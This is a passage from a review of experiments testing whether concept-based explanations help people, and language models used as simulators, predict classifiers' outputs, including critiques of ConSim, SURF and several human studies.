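In the experiments with CRAFT and ACE, the explanations disappeared before the test, so people could use only what they remembered. Other researchers leave the explanation on the screen while people predict the model's output. People then don't have to memorise anything, but they can also predict correctly without having learned how the model works.

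### A weighted list of concepts

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that list concepts with weights. The explanations were for a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. The concepts came from a separate collection of pictures in which people had labelled objects such as beds, lamps and trees.

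Each class has a score, and every concept present in a picture adds its weight to that score. Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the weights to make the scores match the classifier's outputs as closely as possible. They also penalised large weights, which sets many weights to zero and shortens the list of concepts.

This method relates people's labels directly to the classifier's outputs, without using the network's activations as ACE and CRAFT do. A concept can therefore get a large weight for a class just because it often appears in pictures that the classifier puts in that class. The weights also depend on which collection of labelled pictures is used. The main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, but were "plaything" and "road" with another. Either list might help people predict outputs for pictures like those in its collection, but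 the network seems unlikely to recognise a hockey arena by "plaything" and "road".

In the human experiment, participants saw a photograph and a list of concepts, and judged whether each concept was present. The screen calculated scores for four possible classes from their answers. Participants then chose the class they thought the model had predicted, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time.

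Three groups used lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth group saw only ten example pictures that the model had put in a given class, with no concepts. This group resembles the baseline participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments.

The 125 participants came from Mechanical Turk. According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 50 used the list of 32 concepts, and each of the other groups had 25 people. Most participants judged ten photographs, half showing homes or hotels and half showing places such as shops, markets and towns. Those with 32 concepts judged only five photographs, because judging all ten took too long and was overwhelming.

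Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the weighted list gave the same answer as the classifier. A participant who judged every concept correctly would therefore always get the right class. Outside the experiment, the list would sometimes be wrong even when the person using it made no mistakes.

The supplement gives some idea of how often this might happen. The researchers retrained the last layer of a scene classifier to reproduce its original outputs on the two labelled collections, and it matched 75.7% of them on one and 63.7% on the other. A short list of labelled concepts would probably do worse, because the retrained layer could use all of the network's visual features. But the layer also had to choose among all the scene classes, which is harder than choosing among four.

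### How one missed concept changes the prediction

Suppose the classifier labels a photograph of a hotel room "bedroom". The room contains a bed, a lamp and a sofa, but no fireplace. An explanation with invented weights might be:

"Bedroom" score = 3 × bed + 1 × lamp − 1 × sofa

"Living room" score = −2 × bed + 1 × lamp + 3 × sofa + 2 × fireplace

Each concept counts as 1 if the participant marks it as present and 0 if not. The table shows what happens when the participant makes a mistake. Recall is the share of the picture's concepts that the participant found.

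| Concepts marked as present | Recall | "Bedroom" score | "Living room" score | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed, lamp, sofa | 100% | 3 | 2 | Bedroom |
| Bed, sofa | 67% | 2 | 1 | Bedroom |
| Lamp, sofa | 67% | 0 | 4 | Living room |
| Bed, lamp, sofa, fireplace | 100% | 3 | 4 | Living room |

Someone who misses the lamp still predicts the right class, because the lamp counts equally towards both classes, but someone who misses the bed instead predicts the wrong class with the same recall. Someone who mistakes a dark alcove for a fireplace also predicts the wrong class, even after finding every concept that is present. Ramaswamy and colleagues report recall but not how often people marked absent concepts as present, so their recognition figures leave out one source of wrong predictions.

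### More concepts, more time, similar accuracy

| Explanation in view | Concepts recognised (recall) | Median time per picture | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Ten example pictures | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concept explanations offer "little to no advantage" over examples for predicting outputs. The largest difference was 4.8 percentage points, in favor of the 8-concept explanations. If the reported standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points describe differences between participants, the standard error of that difference is about 7.7 points. The true effect of the concepts could then be anything from 11 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment is too small to rule out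 a useful benefit.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of prediction. People in the example group chose a class themselves. For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored the classes using the concepts each participant had marked and counted the highest-scoring class as that participant's prediction. But a participant who overlooks a bed may still see that the room is a hotel bedroom and choose "bedroom" even if another class scores higher. Participants in the concept groups also chose a class at the end, and the accuracy of those choices would be a better measure of forward simulation.

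No group saw only the photographs, and the photographs were not balanced between the classifier's right and wrong outputs. People may often have predicted correctly just by recognising the scene, so we can't tell how much the concepts or the examples added.

The number of concepts had surprisingly little effect on accuracy. People given 32 concepts recognised a much smaller share of them than people given 8, but their marks led to the right class almost as often. Perhaps a single mistake matters less in a longer list because other concepts indicate the same class.

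Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts, based on how well participants recognized concepts and on which explanations they preferred. 82% preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% preferred 64. The extra time that longer lists take is also a good reason to keep them short. But the prediction results don't support a limit of 32 in particular, because accuracy hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts and nobody made predictions with 64.

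### Applying a rule and learning one

Someone can predict the classifier's output by marking the concepts in a photograph and looking for the highest score, yet remember nothing afterwards about which concepts mattered.

When the explanation is out of sight, as in the CRAFT experiments, people have to remember which concepts matter and roughly how much, then notice those concepts in the new picture and weigh them without help. One short rule was usually enough in the husky task. A rule with 16 weights would be very hard to remember, but people could use it well from a printed list.

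Wrong predictions also have different causes in the two designs. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment, the computer did the arithmetic and marking the concepts correctly always gave the correct class, so every error in the concept groups came from misjudging the concepts in the picture. Without the explanation in view, a person may have misjudged a concept, forgotten the rule or never understood it.

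Researchers could separate these skills by having the same people predict the model's outputs twice, first with the list in view and then for new photographs without it. If participants did better in the second test than people who had studied only examples, they would have learned something from using the list. If they did better only while they could see the list, it would be useful as a tool but not for teaching people about the model.

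### Concepts in beer reviews and news articles

An experiment with text found much larger gains. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns 20 concepts during training. Its output depends only on how strongly each concept is present in the text, so the concepts are part of the model rather than an approximation added later.

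Sun and colleagues used language models during training to make ECO-Concept's concepts easier to understand. One language model described a concept from passages where it was strongly active, and another used this description to mark matching words in new texts. The training penalised ECO-Concept when its activations did not match the marked words.

Participants then saw explanations of the classifier's outputs, tried to infer those outputs and rated their confidence. Sun and colleagues used beer reviews and news articles because people had found these two tasks the hardest without explanations. They also tested three other concept methods: COCKATIEL and Concept-Shap, which extract concepts from a classifier after training, and ProtoTEx, which learns typical examples as part of the classifier.

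| Explanation in view | Beer reviews: accuracy | Beer reviews: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| COCKATIEL | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

The accuracies with explanations are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 answers per method and task. If so, ECO-Concept beat COCKATIEL by one answer on the beer reviews and two on the news, far too little to show that it is better. ECO-Concept's gains of 17.5 and 15.9 points over no explanation are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

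It is less clear what people gained, because the explanation they saw was for the same text whose output they had to predict, so it could reveal the answer. If an explanation highlights words about football as an important concept, a reader can guess that the model's output was "sports" without learning how the model would classify another article.

The confidence ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw COCKATIEL's explanations were less confident than people without explanations, though they were right 16 percentage points more often. Sun and colleagues conclude that ECO-Concept increased people's trust in the model's predictions, but confidence was slightly higher only on the news articles and was slightly lower on the beer reviews.

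### Predicting a bird classifier's output without seeing the bird

Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, showed participants only the explanation, not the picture. In their bird classifiers, a network first estimates 278 attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour, and a second model uses them to choose one of 200 species.

The researchers compared three versions of the second model. The first, a linear model, adds up the contributions of single attributes. The second, their own method SPAM, can also give weight to pairs of attributes, such as a red throat together with black wings. In the version they tested, a pair contributes a learned weight multiplied by √(*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ), where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the strengths of the two attributes. With strengths of 0.4 and 0.9 and a weight of 2, the pair adds 2 × √0.36 = 1.2 to the score for a species. The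 third was an ordinary neural network, which LIME explained approximately.

Participants first studied eight pictures with explanations. The model had classified four as species A and four as species B. Participants then saw only the explanations for five new pictures and had to say whether the model had chosen A or B for each. They could look back at the eight examples at any time, so they did not have to remember them.

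With explanations of seven terms, people predicted correctly 71% of the time for SPAM, 67% for the linear model and 65% for LIME. Each experiment had 150 participants. SPAM's lead over LIME is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0002). The evidence for its lead over the linear model is weaker, because the *p*-value of 0.038 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for an advantage for SPAM. A two-sided test would give about 0.08.

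Dubey and colleagues excluded people who got the first of the five questions wrong and calculated accuracy from the other four. With two possible answers, half of random guessers will pass this check, so the results probably still include many inattentive participants. Each group also predicted a different model's outputs, so SPAM's advantage could come from the model as well as from the way it was explained.

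The participants only had to decide which set of examples the new explanation resembled. They did not have to find a red throat in a photograph, which was the hard part for the people in Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment. Label leakage could therefore have raised the participants' scores. An earlier text experiment by Treviso and Martins, which Arora and colleagues mention, has the same weakness because people also predicted outputs from explanations alone.

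In a second experiment, Dubey and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For both SPAM and LIME, accuracy was highest with seven terms and fell with more. This is better evidence for short explanations than the results for 8, 16 and 32 concepts, although participants compared lists rather than recognising concepts in a picture.

### Grandmasters and AlphaZero's moves

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) tested whether four chess grandmasters could learn a model's concepts and then use them without an explanation. The concepts came from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The output to match was AlphaZero's move in a new position rather than a label.

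To find the concepts, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero rated highest with worse sequences it had evaluated, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that consistently separated the two. They kept only concepts that they could teach to an earlier version of the network and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games.

The grandmasters did not receive names or definitions for these concepts. They first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's analysis of the same puzzles. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts without the analysis. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages and numbers of puzzles.

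| Grandmaster | Before studying the analysis | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four chess players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and each of them improved. They are some of the world's strongest players, so it seems unlikely that they were just getting used to chess puzzles.

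There was no control group of grandmasters, so we don't know whether the concepts were responsible for the players' improvement. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style from its analysis. The researchers did run a control when they taught the concepts to the earlier version of the network, which learned more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. A similar control for humans would give some grandmasters the same amount of analysis with the concepts mixed up.

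The scores may also understate what the grandmasters had learned. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another one. They were looking for the best move, and a player can understand why AlphaZero chooses a move and still disagree with it. If they had been asked to predict AlphaZero's move, they might have matched it more often.

### Naming the features a model uses

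In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people which features a model relied on, instead of asking them to predict its outputs. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. The model also used the animal's colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of its blocks. Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant, with the explanations still available. The 71 people who saw only pictures sorted by the model's output were right 80.8% of the time. The 59 who saw concept explanations were right about 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from random answers.

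The concept explanations highlighted regions in example pictures, which participants found hard to interpret. One complained that at least the entire animal was highlighted every time, which doesn't show whether its legs, colour or shape mattered. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the model's output (between 0.21 and 0.34).

A forward simulation test could have given a very different result, because knowing about a feature improves the score only as far as that feature affects the outputs. Changing the legs flipped the model's output in 41.7% of cases, and changing the colour flipped it in 7.1%. The model also identified the animal correctly in 96.7% of test pictures, so someone who looked only at the legs could predict most of its outputs and never notice the colour bias. In Sixt and colleagues' test, missing the colour lowers the score as much as missing the legs. Someone could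 also name the legs, colour and shape correctly but predict the outputs poorly, because they don't know how much each feature affects them.

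## Language models in place of human participants

Most human experiments on concept explanations were too small to distinguish between similar methods. To compare many more explanations, some researchers have replaced human participants with a large language model. This *LLM simulator* receives a prompt describing the explained model, with or without explanations, and predicts that model's outputs on new inputs.

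### The case for a simulator, and two warnings

Colin and colleagues' protocol costs about $50 for each method and task. At that price, testing six methods on twenty classifiers would cost $6,000, and doing so with seven different numbers of concepts would cost $42,000. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) add in *ALMANACS* that developers can't tune a method automatically if people must check every change.

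Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) write in *ConSim* that superficial details of how an explanation is presented can affect how people interpret it. A program can show every explanation in the same format, but language models are sensitive to presentation too. In preliminary tests, Poché and colleagues got the best results when they showed a concept's importance with plus and minus signs, rather than with numbers or words such as "high" and "low".

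ALMANACS, an earlier benchmark, used GPT-4 as the simulator but didn't include concept explanations. Two smaller language models answered yes/no questions on topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. GPT-4 saw ten questions with a model's answers, with or without explanations, and predicted how likely that model was to answer "yes" to a new one. Averaged over all topics, none of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved its predictions.

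GPT-4 can use an explanation that is accurate and easy to apply. To check this, Mills and colleagues built an artificial model whose answers depended on five phrases in each question. GPT-4's prediction error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a vague description of which phrases mattered and 0.16 with the exact weights.

They also had ten people spend 40 hours each on a sample of the same prompts. Overall, no explanation clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. On the hiring questions, however, some explanations helped people but not GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted better than people on almost every topic, so explanations may help it less, and a test with GPT-4 could fail to show the benefit of an explanation that people would find useful.

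Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) give the other warning in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They examined a related score, for which a language model reads a description of a concept and guesses how strongly different words activate it. They rejected this score as unreliable because repeating the measurement or changing the data could give a noticeably different result. Predicting a classifier's label is a different task, but it needs the same reliability check. ConSim varies the texts in its prompts but doesn't report how much the predictions change when the same prompt is run twice.

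### How ConSim explains a text classifier

Fel and colleagues had already applied simulatability to concept explanations, with people and images, in the CRAFT paper, although Poché and colleagues write in ConSim that they know of no earlier work that had done so. ConSim does seem to be the first to use language models to test concept explanations, on a scale that would be impractical with people.

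The framework splits a trained classifier *f* at its penultimate layer. The first part, *h*, turns a text into activations, and the second part, *g*, turns the activations into a score for each class. An extraction method then finds concepts in the activations. ConSim finds one set of concepts for all classes, whereas CRAFT finds a separate set for each class.

Poché and colleagues compared five methods of extracting concepts: non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis (ICA), principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD). CRAFT also uses NMF. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rebuilds the activations from concept strengths, with a training penalty that pushes most strengths towards zero. ICA looks for statistically independent patterns, while PCA and SVD capture as much information as possible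 in a few directions. The researchers also tested treating each neuron in the layer as a concept, without extraction.

The simulator needs a description of each concept. The simpler of two methods lists the five words that activate the concept most strongly, and also the five that activate it least if the concept can take negative values. In the other method, OpenAI's o1 model proposes labels and writes example sentences for each one. The concept gets the label whose sentences activate it most on average.

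A concept's importance for one text is its strength multiplied by the gradient of the class score:

*φ*ₖ = *u*ₖ × ∂(score)/∂*u*ₖ

Suppose a biography has a "surgery" strength of 2, and each unit of surgery adds 1.5 to the "surgeon" score, so the importance of surgery is 3. If two other concepts have importances of 1 and −1, the absolute values add up to 5, and dividing by 5 gives normalised importances of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The simulator's prompt shows these as "++", "+" and "-". It uses a single sign for absolute values from 0.05 to 0.3 and a double sign for larger ones, and leaves out concepts with absolute values below 0.05.

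This measure shows whether a concept raises or lowers the score, which CRAFT's Sobol index does not. Poché and colleagues produce a global explanation by averaging each concept's importance over the training texts assigned to a class.

### Three phases and five kinds of prompt

In the *initial phase*, the simulator receives a description of the task and, in some prompts, a global explanation. In the *learning phase*, it receives 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with a local explanation of each. In the *evaluation phase*, it predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. As in Colin and colleagues' protocol, it never receives explanations of the new texts.

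| Prompt | Global explanation | Texts with outputs | Local explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | no | no | no |
| Task and concepts | yes | no | no |
| Examples only | no | yes | no |
| Examples and global concepts | yes | yes | no |
| Examples, global and local concepts | yes | yes | yes |

The two prompts without concepts are the baselines. Each of the five prompts also has an anonymised version that replaces the class names with codes such as "Class_0".

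As in the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts in each set of 40. Poché and colleagues randomly divided the texts between learning and evaluation.

### One prompt, shortened and scored

Poché and colleagues print an example for a classifier that assigns short biographies to ten professions. NMF extracted 20 concepts, and 15 were important enough to appear in the prompt. This is a shortened version:

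| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Assign each biography to a profession. |
| Words for each concept | Concept 5: nurses, nurse, nursing. Concept 9: surgeon, neurosurgery, surgery. Concept 12: dentistry, dentist, dental. Concept 14: patel, bangalore, delhi. |
| Global importance | Nurse: concept 5 (+). Surgeon: concept 9 (+). Dentist: concepts 12 (+) and 14 (+). |
| Texts with outputs | A woman who works with ear, nose and throat physicians: nurse. A man with a special interest in dental procedures: dentist. |
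| Local importance | First text: concept 5 (+). Second text: concepts 12 (+) and 14 (+). |

The next table shows the simulator's predictions for four of the new biographies. The classifier's outputs are invented to illustrate the scoring.

| New biography | Simulator's prediction | Classifier's output | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a master's degree in psychology | psychologist | psychologist | yes |
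| Practises at a dental clinic in Rajdanga | dentist | dentist | yes |
| Practises at a weight-loss centre in Buffalo | physician | surgeon | no |
| Writes a blog called *Awash with Color* | teacher | photographer | no |

The simulator scores 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Concept 14 suggests that this classifier associated Indian names and places with dentists. Nobody could guess that from the word "dentist", so this is the kind of information an explanation should add.

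Other parts of the prompt are less helpful because they describe the simulator as a classifier and instruct it to predict each text's class, without mentioning that the aim is to reproduce another model's outputs, including its mistakes. Human participants in the fox task, by contrast, knew they were predicting an AI's answers.

One local explanation also seems to contradict the output. The classifier labelled a man with a genetic condition "surgeon", but the explanation gives the surgery concept a minus sign and a journalism concept a plus sign. Perhaps the signs refer to the score for another class, but if so, the simulator's input doesn't show which one.

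### Half a million predictions and one ranking

Poché and colleagues tested five classifiers on each of four datasets: the biographies, two collections of film reviews (IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes) and tweets labelled by emotion. Three of the classifiers were based on the language models DistilBERT, T5 and Llama-3-8B. The other two were versions of DistilBERT and T5 retrained to have no negative activations, because NMF can't handle negative numbers.

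Combining these with the extraction methods, ways of describing concepts, prompts and text samples gave 24,560 settings for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, though an appendix gives the total as 23,360. With 20 test texts per setting, the model made about 490,000 predictions, which cost around $7.

Accuracy varies between datasets, partly because guessing one of ten professions is harder than guessing whether a review is positive. Poché and colleagues therefore compare methods only within the same setting and treat each setting as a vote. In each pairwise comparison, a method gets 2 points for higher accuracy, 1 for a tie and 0 for lower accuracy. A method's win rate is its points divided by the maximum possible. They then rank the methods using Copeland's voting rule, which counts how many rivals each method beats or ties with overall.

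Here is an invented example with three methods:

| Setting | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Average accuracy | 55% | 62% | 50% |

A beats B twice and loses once, for 4 points out of 6 and a win rate of 67%. Both A and B get 5 points out of 6 against C. So A ranks first, B second and C third, even though B's average accuracy is almost seven percentage points higher than A's. The ranking shows which method wins more often but not by how much, so the differences in accuracy are important too.

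### NMF won, but single neurons came close

Across all GPT-4o-mini settings, NMF ranked first, and the sparse autoencoder and ICA tied for second. Single neurons came fourth, followed by no explanation, PCA and SVD. The table compares each method with no explanation.

| Source of the concepts | Win rate against no explanation | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | 65% | +7.6 points |
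| Sparse autoencoder | 57% | +3.9 |
| ICA | 57% | +3.5 |
| Single neurons | 53% | +2.1 |
| PCA | 47% | −1.8 |
| SVD | 44% | −2.8 |

NMF's lead in this table is partly due to the classifiers it was tested on. It could run only on the two retrained classifiers, while the other methods' averages include all five. Where both methods were available, NMF beat single neurons by 1.0 point on average, with a win rate of 53%, and single neurons ranked first for the retrained DistilBERT. On the two retrained classifiers, most of the gain over no explanation therefore seems to come from describing the neurons in words, with factorising them into concepts adding little.

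The results also depend on the dataset. On the biographies, every method beat no explanation. On IMDB, only NMF did.

Most differences between pairs of methods were statistically significant, but the thousands of settings are not independent because they reuse the same 100 sets of 40 texts, five for each combination of dataset and classifier. If one set happens to suit NMF, it affects the results in many settings. The ranking is probably reliable for large differences, such as that between NMF and SVD, but a one-point difference is weak evidence that one method is better.

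### The gains depend on hiding the class names

Explanations from the three best extraction methods made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy when the prompt included the real class names. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with a baseline prompt with the same material but no concepts.

| Explanation added | Real class names | Anonymised classes |
|---|---|---|
| Global concepts, without examples | +1.7 points | +15.0 points |
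| Global concepts, with examples | −0.3 | +5.8 |
| Global and local concepts, with examples | −0.5 | +4.4 |

Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulator doesn't use the concepts when it is given the real class names. It has already learned from its training data what a dentist is, so it can classify the biography itself. A person does something similar when they name the fox in the picture instead of predicting the network's output.

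The 15-point gain is weaker evidence than the 5.8-point gain, because its baseline simulator has neither class names nor examples and can only guess. Any clue to what "Class_0" means will therefore help, and a list of words such as "dental" and "tooth" provides one, even though the explanation is hidden during the test. In the 5.8-point comparison, the baseline prompt includes examples that also let the simulator work out what the codes mean, though 20 examples may not be enough for ten classes.

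Real names helped more than concepts did. With examples but no concepts, replacing the codes with names raised accuracy by 15.2 points.

In ConSim, adding local explanations to global ones lowered accuracy by 0.2 points with real names and by 1.6 points with codes. CRAFT's concept attribution maps, by contrast, helped people a lot in the husky task. ConSim's local explanations only list signs and don't mark where each concept occurs in the text.

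### Plain words and the number of concepts

The five-word descriptions worked better than o1's labels on all four datasets. The paper's text says the labels did worse than no explanation on half the datasets, but its table shows this only for IMDB.

The labels may have done worse because o1 proposed them without seeing the concepts. It would be unlikely to suggest "Indian names and places" for a classifier of professions, and the closest label on its list would obscure what the concept represented. The five words are less neat than a label, but they come directly from the classifier's activations. ConSim didn't test the more computationally demanding approach of having a language model label a concept after reading the texts that activate it most, so the result isn't evidence against that approach.

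Poché and colleagues tried seven numbers of concepts, from 3 to 500, and used separate texts to choose the best number for each method and dataset. The best number was often very high, but each prompt included only the concepts with a normalised importance above 0.05 for at least one class. The finding therefore doesn't show that the simulator benefited from reading hundreds of concepts, and it is compatible with Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to show people no more than 32.

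### Agreement between simulators, and with people

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These tests covered 960 settings and used both the biographies and the tweets, with the two retrained classifiers. NMF came first with both Gemini models and with the original simulator. Single neurons, the sparse autoencoder and ICA took the next three places, and PCA, SVD and no explanation took the last three.

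| Source of the concepts | Gain with Gemini Flash | Gain with Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| NMF | +14.3 points | +15.7 points |
| Single neurons | +13.0 | +12.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | +12.1 | +13.6 |
| ICA | +11.3 | +10.7 |
| PCA | +1.0 | +3.3 |
| SVD | +0.1 | +2.9 |

The gains are larger than GPT-4o-mini's overall averages. But the smaller experiment left out the film reviews, where concepts had helped least, so the difference doesn't show that Gemini uses explanations better.

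The agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking is specific to GPT-4o-mini. But the three simulators are similar models given the same prompts, so they could share strengths and weaknesses that people don't have. For example, a person might struggle to keep track of 15 numbered concepts, while a language model can refer back to any of them.

ConSim includes no human experiment. Poché and colleagues cite work by De Bona and co-authors in which language models' results correlated with people's, but they acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank these methods in the same order. CRAFT's lead over ACE in the human tests is only loosely consistent with NMF's first place in ConSim, because ConSim didn't test ACE's clustering and the two image methods differ in many other ways.

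A small human study could settle much of this. It would need to test only a few of the methods, such as NMF, single neurons and SVD, on one dataset, and give participants the same material the simulators read.

### Why SVD can look better on other measures

Researchers usually judge concept methods with automatic metrics. Faithfulness metrics measure how much of the network's information the concepts preserve, and complexity metrics measure things like how many concepts are active at once. SVD does very well on one kind of faithfulness because, for a given number of concepts, no other factorisation of the activations can rebuild them with a smaller squared error.

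The toy example used earlier to explain CRAFT shows why this may not help a reader. NMF described three image crops with a snow concept and a fur concept. SVD can also rebuild the same activations exactly from two concepts:

| Crop | NMF: snow | NMF: fur | SVD: first concept | SVD: second concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare snow | 2 | 0 | 3.7 | −2.5 |
| Animal's flank | 0 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Flank against snow | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

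Both methods are perfectly faithful by this measure. But SVD's first concept is active in every crop, and its second is positive for fur and negative for snow. Someone looking at the crops where the first concept is strongest would see both snow and fur and struggle to name what they share.

Poché and colleagues compared simulatability with eleven automatic metrics using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The four faithfulness metrics had positive correlations, from 0.28 to 0.46. The strongest correlation was −0.62, with the share of concepts active in a typical text. Simulators predicted better when each text activated a small share of the concepts, as usually happens with NMF and sparse autoencoders.

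The paper describes simulatability as a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity. That may be right, but the evidence supports using few active concepts more than it supports simplicity in general. Of the seven complexity metrics, only the two that count active concepts had clearly negative correlations, and four of the others had slightly positive ones.

### Are the faithfulness metrics themselves sound?

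A modest correlation with faithfulness could also mean that the metrics measure faithfulness badly. Kumar and Ahuja argued in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) that most of these metrics do. CRAFT's test, for example, sets a concept's strength to zero and records the change in the class score. It is unclear whether this removes the concept cleanly, and, as with pixel deletion, the result may be unlike anything the network normally processes.

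Other measures rebuild the activations from the concepts, run the rest of the network and compare the new output with the original. This ignores the importance scores, which a reader needs to get from the concepts to an output. Kumar and Ahuja instead propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which calculates each class score directly from the explanation:

predicted score = Σₖ (importance of concept *k*) × (strength of concept *k*)

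SURF then measures two errors over all classes, one in the scores and one in the probabilities. Suppose the network gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 and "husky" 0.1, but the explanation implies 0.7 and 0.3. The probability error is 0.2, because the explanation shifts that much probability from "wolf" to "husky".

The measures were tested on three explanations. The first was a perfect explanation, made from the weights of the network's own final layer. The second had randomised importance scores, and the third had randomised concepts as well. A good measure should give no error for the first explanation and large errors for the others. ICE and ConceptSHAP are earlier concept methods that came with their own faithfulness measures.

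| Explanation | ICE's measure: outputs matched | ConceptSHAP's measure: outputs matched | SURF: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 9.0% | 0.000 |
| Random importance scores | 100% | 9.0% | 0.862 |
| Random scores and concepts | 3.3% | 97.6% | 0.883 |

ICE's measure does not detect the random importance scores at all. ConceptSHAP's measure uses an extra network trained to map concepts to outputs, and in this version it gives random concepts much higher scores than perfect ones.

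This affects how to read ConSim's correlations, because two of its four faithfulness metrics compare outputs after rebuilding the activations, as ICE's measure does, and a third uses ConceptSHAP's formula. None of the three would reliably detect wrong importance scores, even though the simulator's prompt includes those scores. Applying SURF to the same text classifiers would give a fairer comparison and should be feasible because both methods work at the end of the network.

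Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven concept methods on a network that sorts pictures into 101 classes, with five concepts per class, and concluded that none was faithful. The sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error, at 0.195. CRAFT's error was 0.878, almost as bad as a random explanation's, although the class with the highest calculated score matched the network's output for 90.6% of the pictures.

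CRAFT's high error may partly reflect how SURF uses CRAFT's importance scores. SURF multiplies these scores by the concept strengths, as if they were weights, but the scores are Sobol indices, which don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the classifier's output. But a person reading CRAFT's ranking can't tell this either.

CRAFT still helped people a great deal in the husky task. The task had only two classes and one obvious cue, so people didn't need to reproduce exact scores or know how the network rated every other label. An explanation that fails SURF's test can still give people a rule that works well for a simple choice.

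## Whether language-model simulators use the explanations

In ConSim, concept explanations helped GPT-4o-mini only when the prompt replaced the class names with codes. Poché and colleagues suspected that, with the real names, the simulator took a shortcut and ignored the concepts. Poché and a partly new team tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). The ranking of concept methods mostly stayed the same, but the team found that a simulator can score well without learning anything about the explained model. When the prompt gives the real class names, the simulator can classify the texts itself, and when it gives codes, the simulator can use the explanation to work out which class each code stands for.

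### The ranking, tested again

The new experiments kept ConSim's three phases, prompt types and sets of 40 texts, half of which the explained model had misclassified. Poché and colleagues used one ready-made classifier per dataset instead of training several. These classifiers can have negative activations, so the team replaced NMF with Semi-NMF, a variant that allows them. They kept the biographies and both collections of film reviews, replaced the tweets with another emotion dataset, and added news articles and GoEmotions, a collection with 28 emotion labels. For the biographies and GoEmotions, each test covered only three classes that the classifier often confused, such as dentist, physician and surgeon.

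They also used 50 random samples of texts per setting and averaged the results in groups of five, so each score came from 100 predictions instead of 20. At an accuracy of 70%, this reduces the standard error of a score from about 10 percentage points to 4.6, if the answers are independent.

The team first tested a reconstruction of ConSim's original prompt on the biographies, the two collections of film reviews and the emotion dataset. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, the sparse autoencoder ranked first, followed by ICA and Semi-NMF. All three did better than no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. This is fairly reassuring because the simulator, the classifiers and the emotion dataset were new.

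Poché and colleagues then reorganised the prompt. They put each local explanation next to its text, described importance in words such as "highly supportive" instead of plus and minus signs, and asked for one prediction at a time. Scores rose significantly for eight of the ten kinds of prompt, and the results in the two formats were strongly correlated (0.87). With the new format and all six datasets, the sparse autoencoder again came first, but Semi-NMF overtook ICA. They also tried labels written by a language model, which ConSim had left out because of their cost. Listing the words that most activate a concept worked significantly better than these labels in five of six comparisons.

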